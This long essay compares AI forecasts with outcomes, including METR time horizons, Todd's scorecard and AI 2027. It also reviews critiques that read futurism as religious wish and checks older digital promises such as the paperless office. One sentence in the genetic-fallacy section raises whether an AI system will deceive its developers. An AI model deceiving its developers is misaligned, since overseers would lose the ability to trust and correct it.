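Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI time horizons for 2026 was out of date within weeks. On 14 January she expected the longest 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

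Her mistake was to start from the slow trend of 2019 to 2025 and add only a little in case the faster recent trend continued. Her new guess may never be scored, because she doubted METR could build enough long tasks to check it. Her January revenue forecast was closer. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $110 billion a year by December, and the first two had reached $100 billion by July. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of ten predictions for the year, reports another early miss. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, disproving a prediction that AI would still play such games worse than a typical ten-year-old.

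In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, included his own forecasts, which had also misjudged the trends.

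| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
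| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. It was wrong by 28 years, the largest miss in the table. Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

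Todd's evidence is strong on the questions he covers, but he believes that transformative AI may be near, and his choice of questions favours that view. They include benchmarks, mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. The six misses are also closer to one large error than to six separate ones, because anyone who expected the older, slower trend to continue would have got most of the table wrong.

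Todd is also lenient with company leaders. He says readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A forecast that comes true a year late has still missed its date. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger applies this stricter rule in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and finds that only one of five settled forecasts came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent forecasts, which are likely to be the boldest, so its sample is no fairer than Todd's.

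### The sceptics' own record

Criticism of AI often contains predictions too, so Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objections alongside Kurzweil's book in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his own predictions easy to check by publishing a dated list on 1 January 2018. It covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with some predictions running to 2050. He began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He grades himself, but anyone can compare his marks with the original list.

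Few sceptical claims are so precise. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title gives no date or measure of progress, the same weakness as in Kurzweil's forecast about disappearing computers. If it meant that systems based on neural networks would soon stop improving much, it was plainly wrong, as the results of the tournament held later that year show. The narrower claim that making the networks larger would not be enough is harder to judge, because developers have also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software tools. Marcus has since defended that claim and cited the use of such tools as support.

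In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted breakthroughs in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which proved Schmidt right.

Sceptics have made mistakes about business as well. In a talk in November 2024, the technology critic Ed Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Luu compared this claim with Meta's accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta was not dying in any ordinary sense, since its revenue and profit both kept rising. Revenue grew by 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Profit growth slowed each year, from 48 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in early 2026, which might suggest that heavy spending is a burden.

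Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to scepticism but concludes that the record on capabilities favours the bullish side. He thinks the best remaining objections concern how fast and how far change will go. Sceptics who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now were right, but Todd and most other forecasters had expected the same, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story had no AI-driven growth in GDP even in 2026.

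### From capabilities to society

Forecasters have done worst where the result depended on what other people chose to do. In the evaluation of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the technical claims were generally more accurate than the social ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, about the structure of the industry, was that openly available models would fade, but Chinese companies have kept releasing strong ones.

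In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as a miss because radiologists did not become obsolete. Like the forecast that AI will replace programmers, Hinton's depended on how employers would respond as well as on what AI could do.

Most forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, as they did benchmark scores. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue measures more than capability, because customers have to choose to pay. But a company can sell a great deal of AI before its customers reorganise their work, so revenue is weak evidence about productivity or jobs.

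Social forecasts sometimes predict too little change. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. Collier, noting that Kokotajlo had expected new chip factories too soon, suggested that people with his views underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. His forecast about chip factories, Kurzweil's about hardware and the tournament's about climate are some evidence for Collier's view, but three examples are too few to prove a general rule.

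Grading is also looser for social predictions. In *AI 2027*, companies remove employees sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reviewed the scenario and saw the same political logic in the American government's 2026 attempt to exclude Anthropic from federal contracts, which a judge blocked. But the target, the actor and the date were different, so a strict grader would not count the prediction as a success. If matches this loose counted, almost any conflict between a government and an AI company would have confirmed the scenario.

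Nobody has yet tested whether accuracy about benchmarks carries over to jobs or politics, the way the tournament compared short-run accuracy with views on long-run risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same gap for AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions but may do worse on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, which ask what would follow if some event occurred. Most claims about AI and society are conditional, for example that employers will respond in a certain way if AI can do certain work. Such forecasts are hard to score even when the AI arrives on time, because nobody can observe what employers would have done without it.

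## Reading the forecasts as expressions of a wish

Scoring shows whether a forecast came true, but not why anyone made it or why others wanted to believe it. Some scholars of rhetoric and religion study those questions by reading futurist books and essays as a critic reads a novel or a sermon. They find old wishes expressed in the language of engineering, above all the wish to escape death, scarcity and politics. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest case for this reading in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013). The essay sets out seven distinctions that he thinks futurists must blur to sound convincing.

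### Many technologies, one destiny

Carrico begins by arguing that there is "no such thing as technology" in general, only particular tools and techniques. People are using some of these, repairing others, throwing others away and still seeking investors for others. Some, such as clothes and farmland, are so familiar that nobody calls them technology any more. He argues that it therefore makes no sense to say that technology is accelerating, though he concedes that certain research programmes "seem to be accelerating for now" while others slow down, stall or disappear.

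This argument proves less than Carrico wants. Nobody pays "the price level" either, only the prices of bread, rent and other goods, yet statisticians measure inflation by choosing a basket of goods and weighting them. Someone could measure technology the same way. The result would depend on the weights, which is why computing power and productivity show such different trends over the last seventy years. Carrico has given readers a good reason to ask which technologies a forecaster has counted and how heavily, but it still makes sense to ask whether technology is accelerating.

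His concession weakens his case more than he seems to notice. Transformative AI requires fast progress in computing and AI research, which are the kind of research programmes he allows can accelerate for now. The dispute is then about how long that acceleration will last, which close reading can't settle. He also pictures each technology as following its own path, whereas Good argued that machine intelligence could do the research for all the others.

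Carrico next separates progress from destiny. Progress, he argues, is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends. For example, teaching that raises exam scores but discourages critical thinking is an "enhancement" only to someone who cares more about the exam. He therefore asks whom an enhancement serves, what it is for, and what its drawbacks and risks are. He accuses futurists of avoiding these questions by treating their own aims as neutral or their predictions as inevitable. He says they treat Moore's law as a "destiny engine", reasoning that because transistor counts keep doubling, human-level AI must arrive, and then superhuman AI, whether or not anyone wants it.

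Carrico borrows here from the French critic Roland Barthes, who described myth as a way of speaking that makes human arrangements sound like facts of nature. The sentence "technology is accelerating" omits the engineers, investors, regulators and voters who might have chosen differently. Carrico thinks this omission usually helps those who already hold power, because people don't argue with what they think is inevitable.

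The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar point in *More Everything Forever* (2025), where he writes that Moore's law was "a decision" that computer-industry executives made and sustained with enormous amounts of money and planning. That is true, but people's choices can still be predictable. Commuters choose to drive to work, and planners forecast rush-hour traffic quite well. A trend that depends on choices lasts as long as the reasons for those choices do, and rival chipmakers had strong reasons to keep up with one another.

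### From marketing to salvation

Carrico finds mainstream futurology in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. He calls the trends in them "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". He thinks a business forecaster is partly telling people what to buy, as a fashion authority does when announcing next season's colours. He regards scenarios as poor science fiction, with scenery but no real plot or characters, so that audience members can imagine themselves in the scene as they would with an advertisement.

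What Carrico calls "superlative" futurism expands this sales talk into a promise of transcendence. It takes an ordinary public concern and removes the limits. He matches its three main promises to the traditional attributes of God.

| Ordinary concern | Superlative promise | Attribute of God |
|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and usable software | Superintelligence | All-knowing |
| Medical research and access to care | Supercapacitation: vastly enhanced bodies and very long or endless life | All-powerful |
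| Public welfare | Superabundance: plenty for everyone, with no need for politics | All-good |

Carrico thinks the promises seem plausible partly because audiences already know this pattern from religion. He calls the believers "infantile wish-fulfillment fantasists" who expect to arrive in person at a destination called The Future. In a later, less insulting version of the argument, Carrico (2016) wrote that futurology gives history a coherence that reassures elites and a destiny that consoles people who face ignorance, suffering and death.

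The comparison works well for superintelligence and fairly well for supercapacitation, but it is strained for superabundance, because a machine could produce plenty without caring about anyone. It is also too broad. Most governments promise knowledge, health and prosperity, so a university, a hospital and a welfare office would match the same three attributes. Superlative futurism differs in promising these things without limit, which requires much stronger evidence than a promise of better hospitals.

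Carrico also criticises "supernative" opponents of the futurists, who want to protect a fixed human nature, for tending to take the futurists' extraordinary claims at face value. His example is C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* (1944) of a coming class of "Conditioners" able to remake humanity. Carrico's observation is an early description of what is now called criti-hype, criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings.

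Carrico's remaining distinctions are less about acceleration. He separates transhumanism, the project of engineering better humans, from scholarship on whom the word "human" has left out. He also separates futurist ideas from futurist movements, which have members, funders and reputations to protect. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Carrico asks whether readers should treat Bostrom's papers partly as promotion. He contrasts The Future, a single destination imagined from the present, with "futurity", the openness created by many people with different interests still deciding what to do.

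### Apocalypse, eugenics and company essays

In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble looks for the same wish in much earlier technology. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci cites the book for the point that Western technology often developed through openly religious projects, such as preparing for Christ's thousand-year reign or regaining the perfection that Adam lost.

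Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a feeling of alienation in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which people can live there. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. His later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), relies mainly on two books by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and compares them with texts such as the Book of Revelation. In the modern books, human bodies learn slowly, forget and die, until people copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. Kurzweil openly described his own work as a "spiritual quest". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream in current talk about AI, which promises to repair a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from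 it.

Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, to find out what engineers thought. Many people there told him that they had never discussed these ideas before. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, recruited through robotics websites, 30 percent had read at least one of the books, but that doesn't show how many believed them. Geraci concludes that the apocalyptic promises do not affect the details of robotics research but do influence public expectations and funding. He thought the belief was more common among AI researchers, though his only evidence was conference programmes and the remarks of others. If most engineers built their machines without thinking about salvation, the wish for it can explain some of the publicity and money but little of the technical progress.

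Geraci's most promising evidence is a comparison with Japan. Some Japanese factories had Shinto priests perform rituals when they introduced robots, and he argues that Shinto and Buddhism, which allow objects to be sacred, led people to imagine robots as partners in this world. The facts about machines are the same in both countries, so a difference in forecasts would suggest that culture shapes the forecasts. But Geraci gives a handful of examples, does not count forecasts in either country, and calls for considerably more data.

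The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the wish instead to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of that movement, and that its discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements concerned with enhancing humanity, reasoning better or safeguarding the far future. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of one that is supposed to know everything.

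The evidence in their 2024 paper is a genealogy of people, organisations and texts, including a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. Globaia's outline of the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to the same year. A genealogy can show who influenced whom, but it is weaker evidence about the motives of an engineer who has never read Huxley. Globaia acknowledges in the outline that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

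Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, turns to the companies and compares two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote about a thousand words, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote about ten thousand under the same title as Becker's chapter. Barkett finds that both authors:

- distance themselves from hype and then make enormous claims
- present advanced AI as the next stage of human history
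- mention risks without letting them weaken the optimism
- describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning business

Amodei criticised people who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecast that the human lifespan would double and most cancer would be eliminated. Altman summed up decades of rival approaches and investment decisions as "deep learning worked", which makes a series of choices sound like a natural event.

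Since the two companies compete and have different cultures, Barkett takes the similarity as a sign that their shared position shapes what their leaders write. But both leaders may simply have seen the same evidence of rapid progress. The method also makes it hard for an author to escape the charge, because it treats a confident claim as prophecy and a cautious one as a way of seeming reasonable. Barkett does offer a test, whether the caution narrows the claims that follow, and judges that Amodei's did not. But Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments, and his main estimate was that AI would make biology about ten times faster. He also said he was open to a much larger figure, so the caveats narrowed his main estimate but not the range he would consider. Barkett adds that close reading can't show whether readers believe any of this.

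Becker relies the least on texts alone. He interviewed Chalmers, the chip engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu, the neurobiologist Michael Hendricks and the chemist Fraser Stoddart, among others, though Kurzweil declined to speak to him. Becker identifies a wish behind Kurzweil's forecasts and connects it to the death of Kurzweil's father in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's things, has fed his father's writings into a chatbot, and hopes that future machines will produce a much better copy of him. In the world of the Singularity, Becker writes, "nobody's dad would die". He also calls the argument from stacked S-curves "flat-out wishcasting".

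But most of the chapter is about physics, chemistry and neuroscience. Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines, told Becker that machines modelled on cars or bicycles are "never going to work" at the scale of molecules, where heat jostles everything and materials behave differently. His objection is equally strong whether or not Kurzweil's forecasts stem from the loss of his father.

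### What the futurists reply

At the 2008 Singularity Summit, an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether the Singularity had become a religious movement within science. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a short report of the exchange, he answered that the idea "did not start from religion" but from "over 30 years of technology trends research". He admitted that some of the ideas "look like a way of transcending our limitations", and added that one could say the same of technology in general.

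Vinge had noticed the resemblance much earlier. In the afterword to a 1986 novel, which Becker quotes, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 was coinciding with objective evidence of a coming singularity. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* more combatively declares that the Singularity "makes Gods and religions redundant". This is an odd defence against the charge that the Singularity promises what religions promise, since something that replaces religion usually serves the same purpose.

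Other futurists accept the description. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, said in 1994 that the "need for transcendence" is "deeply built into humanity" and that technology would soon be able to meet it. *Technological singularity as religious* (2011), written by a transhumanist and long-time student of Mormonism, objects only to the assumption that being religious is a weakness.

Torres has called TESCREAL "a new, secular religion". In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders, since Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay kills people, both assume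 that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide it. But Brennan's main reply is that the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years.

Brennan's answer is stronger than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil responded to the claim that his idea came from grief by saying it came from trend research, but the origin of a forecast does not determine whether it is right.

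### Whether a wish counts against a forecast

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The astronomer Johannes Kepler searched for laws of planetary motion because he wanted to find God's design in the heavens, and the laws he found are correct. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a form of this reasoning among some AI ethicists, who argue that the influence of TESCREAL ideas undermines both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A bad motive may well be a reason to distrust someone with power, but whether an AI system will deceive its developers depends on the system, not on where the worry came from.

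A forecast's resemblance to religion is also weak evidence that it is false, because many true beliefs resemble religion. Climate science describes human fault, an approaching catastrophe and a need to change how people live. Carrico writes that the global temperature is "ominously rising", and he is right to treat that as a fact, however apocalyptic it sounds. The resemblance also depends on how religion is defined. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition, which is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Under that definition, a philosopher's writing about animal rights might count as religious. Geraci does not use the resemblance to dismiss the forecasts, though. He says that the religious ideas in these books matter whether or not their predictions are accurate.

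A wish can even help make a forecast true. Barkett cites sociologists who study how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, all of which make success more likely. Some progress in AI has surely happened because people wanted it and paid for it. A critic who shows that hope drives investment in AI has therefore given a reason to expect more progress, within the limits of physics.

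An expert's wish for an outcome weakens their testimony that it will happen. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date, and an expert then announces that it will. If such experts are four times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the expert would say so in either case, out of hope or to raise money, the announcement provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than fall. Evidence that the reader can check without trusting the expert, such as a mathematical proof or a test result, is just as strong whatever the expert wishes.

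The explanation is also hard to apply to gloomy forecasts, such as Vinge's and *AI 2027*. Carrico treats hope and fear as mirror images, and says that superlative futurism feeds on a terror of death. But if hope and fear both count as signs of the same wish, the explanation fits any forecast, and it can't account for why one person expects AI to automate coding in 2027 and another in 2070. We would need statistical evidence to tell whether people's hopes shift the dates they predict.

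Kurzweil's own predictions show that the wish behind a forecast reveals little about its accuracy. He hoped for machine intelligence, molecular factories that would build almost any product from cheap raw materials, and scanners able to record a living brain in fine detail. All three served the hope of outliving the body, and he expected them by the 2020s. AI systems now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But nobody has built the molecular factories, and Becker reports that the best non-invasive brain scans in 2024 were not appreciably sharper than those in 2000. Anyone who judged the three predictions by their motive would have rated them the same. Carrico's own advice to look at each technology separately would have been more useful.

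### "Always only failed"

In his 2013 essay, Carrico wrote that the champions of AI had "always only failed" in expecting it to arrive soon. This was close to the truth, although they had been right about narrower matters, such as chess. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on making machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these in two months. In 1962 Good thought that a computer able to design better computers would probably exist by 1978. Even Chalmers, who takes the Singularity seriously, describes the history of AI as "a long series of optimistic predictions" followed by disappointment.

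Carrico used this record to predict what would come next, and he was wrong. He wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI "any time soon" than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. Eleven years later Altman described how people had learned to "melt sand", add impurities, make chips and end up with increasingly capable AI. Today's systems do the first three things on the Dartmouth list and help improve their successors. Carrico was right that more transistors would not be enough, because developers also needed new training methods, a lot of data and investors willing to pay. But cheap computing, which he had dismissed, was one of the main ingredients.

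Carrico could reply that superintelligence has still not arrived and that he had a richer idea of intelligence in mind. In his essay, he complains that AI's champions neglect the social, bodily and historical sides of intelligence. This reply has some merit, since current models are noticeably weaker at tasks that require judgement or involve other people. But he never named a task that would change his mind, so he could give the same reply to almost any result. When a reader of *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell* (Carrico, 2015) pointed out that he made predictions too, he answered that the remark in question was only "characterizing a present state of affairs". That defence does not cover his comparison with a pile of sand, which is about what will not happen soon.

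Becker's chapter has a milder version of the problem. He wrote that artificial general intelligence is "a long, long way off" if it requires something with the power of a human brain and its connections to the body. The systems that now do research-level mathematics have no body and did not need a detailed copy of the brain. He also quoted Rodney Brooks's 2024 warning that another "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, might be just around the corner, but progress has sped up since then.

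### What the critics can still claim

Suspecting that a forecast expresses a wish is still a good reason to ask for more evidence, especially when the forecast is vague. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". If an audience wants a prediction to be true and nobody has said what would count as failure, few people will notice when it fails, which is another reason to insist on a checkable claim and an outside judge. The systems with defined tasks that Gebru and Torres prefer have a similar advantage, because people can check whether they do their jobs safely.

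The critics are most useful when they show what the forecasts leave out. Kurzweil writes that "we will" have nanotechnology and fill the universe with intelligence, but Becker notes that "we could choose to" would be more accurate. Becker argues that Kurzweil's wording relieves inventors of responsibility, since nobody can blame them for a future that was coming anyway. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes the beliefs behind such language, that technology is the main cause of social change, that this change is progress, and that technology solves problems better than anything else, including politics.

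The omissions matter because people draw practical conclusions from the forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that the resulting deaths are "a form of murder". This follows only if AI would produce the cures, the cures would reach the people who are dying, and faster development would not kill others, all of which Andreessen takes for granted. Barkett adds that the company essays present the sick and the poor as people AI will rescue, though they had no say in what the rescue should look like.

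Most of these gaps are in social predictions. Carrico's questions hardly affect a forecast that AI will make drug discovery ten times faster. But whether disease will disappear as a result also depends on who runs the trials, what the drugs cost, and whether patients far from a hospital can get them. Carrico separates medical research from access to care, which is a reminder to check both, since Kurzweil's curves don't measure access.

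## Earlier digital promises and what came of them

For at least fifty years, writers have promised that computers would spread power, knowledge and leisure. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check. Some failed, and others came true decades late or only in part. But several confident dismissals of new technology were just as wrong.

### Winner on the computer revolution

In 1982 Time magazine chose the computer as its "Man of the Year". In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Winner (1984) criticised the "almost religious conviction" that computers and electronic information would automatically produce a better world. He quoted the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who expected politics to become "a giant teleconference", and the writer James Martin, who promised an end to boring jobs and long commutes.

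Winner traced these hopes to four assumptions: people lack information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information makes society more democratic and equal. He thought each was wrong or badly incomplete. The US Army was turning away many recruits who could not read its manuals, although school and the mass media had given them plenty of information. Knowledge can give people power, as when a citrus farmer learns that frost is coming and protects the crop, but people can understand a political problem and still be powerless to solve it. He argued that democracy depends above all on people's right to rule and their willingness to act together.

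Winner also doubted that cheap personal computers would make people more equal, since large organisations could buy better ones. He argued that owning a computer no more made someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider made them a match for the US Air Force. He thought a computerised society could be democratic and equal, but only if people worked deliberately to make it so.

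He expected large corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armies to gain most from computers, and warned that everyday transactions would leave "digitized footprints" for others to follow. Both forecasts have held up well. He was less accurate in expecting the vast majority of new jobs to be low-paid service work, because American employment has since grown at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale. He also wrote that cash machines had largely done away with small local bank branches, but the number of American branches kept rising until 2009.

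### From communes to *Wired*

By the mid-1990s the internet had revived the same hopes. Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, traced them to two groups that had once fought each other. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies occupying People's Park in Berkeley. Radicals from the hippie side later hoped for an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while free-market conservatives hoped for an "electronic marketplace" where entrepreneurs could compete without government interference. According to Barbrook and Cameron, believers in the Californian Ideology saw no need to choose between the two, because they expected the technology by itself to bring about a digital utopia in which "everybody will be both hip and rich".

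Their main evidence against the free-market version is the history of computing. The American government paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first twenty years, the defence budget subsidised successive generations of computers, and hobbyists invented the personal computer. This is good evidence against crediting the technology to private enterprise alone, but weaker evidence about whether companies or governments would run the internet better once it existed.

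John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the most famous statement of the libertarian hope. On 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that restricted indecent speech online, Barlow told the world's governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He said internet users had no need to fear governments' methods of enforcement, and that censorship would work only for "a small time".

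The US Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules the next year, giving Barlow the result he wanted from one of the governments he had rejected. Section 230, another part of the same act, still shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. China, one of the countries he named, still blocks much of the foreign internet thirty years later. In 2004, Barlow said of his earlier optimism that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

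In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, the historian Turner asks how computers came to stand for freedom. In 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks to protest against a university that treated them as data. By the 1990s, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT was promising that the internet would "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control, and help harmonize people".

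Turner follows one network of people through this change. In 1968 Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for young people setting up communes, and it offered deerskin jackets alongside the latest Hewlett-Packard calculators. In 1985 he brought former hippies and computer enthusiasts together on the WELL, an early online discussion system. Members of his circle, including Barlow, helped create *Wired* magazine in 1993. They reported on communities they had built themselves, and people took their financial success as evidence that their view of technology was right.

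Barbrook and Cameron see the alliance of hippies and free-market conservatives as a bizarre mixture. Turner finds it less surprising because the commune-builders had already given up on politics in the 1960s. They expected tools and changed minds to transform society, so they sacrificed little by joining politicians who wanted less government. His account better explains why the promises included so little about laws, taxes or institutions. But he studied an unusually influential group, whose beliefs may not have been typical of the engineers who built the internet.

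### The paperless office

In 1975 a BusinessWeek article made the paperless office famous. Afflictor's *Will The Office Change All That Much?* reprints its opening, which contains several forecasts with specific dates. George Pake, the head of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly predicted that by 1995 he would read his files and messages on a screen with a keyboard. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected that businesses' use of paper for records and letters would be falling by 1980 and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990. Evelyn Berezin, whose company made text-editing typewriters, replied that changing how people work always takes longer than expected.

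Berezin was right about the timing. World consumption of office paper rose from 70 million tons in 1980 to almost 150 million in 1997, according to BBC News. Computers helped cause the increase. Sellen and Harper report in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* that e-mail raised an organisation's paper use by 40 percent on average. In 1993 the advertising agency Chiat/Day tried to force its employees to work without paper by getting rid of desks and filing cabinets. They stored paper in their cars and hauled it around the office on toy wagons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?*

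*The myth of “The Myth of the Paperless Office”* (John Q, 2007), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin, found that American consumption of office paper grew by 5.7 percent a year from 1985 to 1999 and then shrank by 0.9 percent a year. By 2007 it was about 40 percent below the earlier trend. Sellen and Harper's *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, whose title made the paperless office a standard example of a failed promise, came out in 2001, two years after the peak.

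The date of the peak is uncertain, since The Christian Science Monitor reported that sales of plain office paper were still growing slowly in 2005. Readers of Quiggin's post suggested that double-sided printing explained much of the fall. The later decline is clearer. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global forest products facts and figures 2023* (2024) puts world production of graphic paper, used for printing and writing, at 84 million tonnes in 2023, the lowest since 1987. *Global forest products facts and figures 2024* (2025) reports a recovery of just 1 percent in 2024. PaperAge reports that American shipments of printing and writing paper fell by 8 percent in 2025.

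If American paper use peaked in 1999, the decline began about twenty years later than Giuliano forecast. Offices still use paper, so the promise of a strictly paperless office remains unfulfilled.

Quiggin expected videoconferencing to follow a similar path. It had been possible for decades, but he thought it would stay rare until every office computer had a good camera and a fast connection. When the pandemic closed offices in 2020, most of that equipment was already in place. Americans have since worked more than a quarter of their paid days at home, up from about 7 percent in 2019. Martin's promise about commuting came partly true after forty years, but only after the pandemic forced employers to try remote work.

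### The internet and democracy

Licklider predicted in 1980 that an election campaign would become "a months-long series of communications among candidates, propagandists, commentators", pressure groups and voters. That describes a campaign on social media well. He also hoped computers would make most citizens informed about government and involved in it, but it is much harder to check whether they have.

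Turnout in American presidential elections rose from about 52 percent of eligible voters in 1996 to about 64 percent in 2024, which seems to support him. But the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, calculated that 72 percent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. Neither figure shows what the internet caused. Americans may have voted more because they had come to fear the other party, and much of the rise in the global figure is due to V-Dem's reclassification of India.

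The evidence on who controls the internet is clearer. Uluorta and Quill argue in *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (2022) that the electronic agora has become largely unregulated social media, and the electronic marketplace a few platforms on which other businesses depend. Barlow was right that almost anyone would be able to publish to the world, but he did not foresee how much power companies would have over which posts people see.

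### Online courses, self-driving cars and nuclear power

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-taught a free online course on AI that attracted about 160,000 students. The next year he told *Wired* that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education, and that his company Udacity might be one of them. His prediction can't be fully judged until 2062, but the early results were poor. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that only about 3 percent of people who registered for Harvard's and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 completed them.

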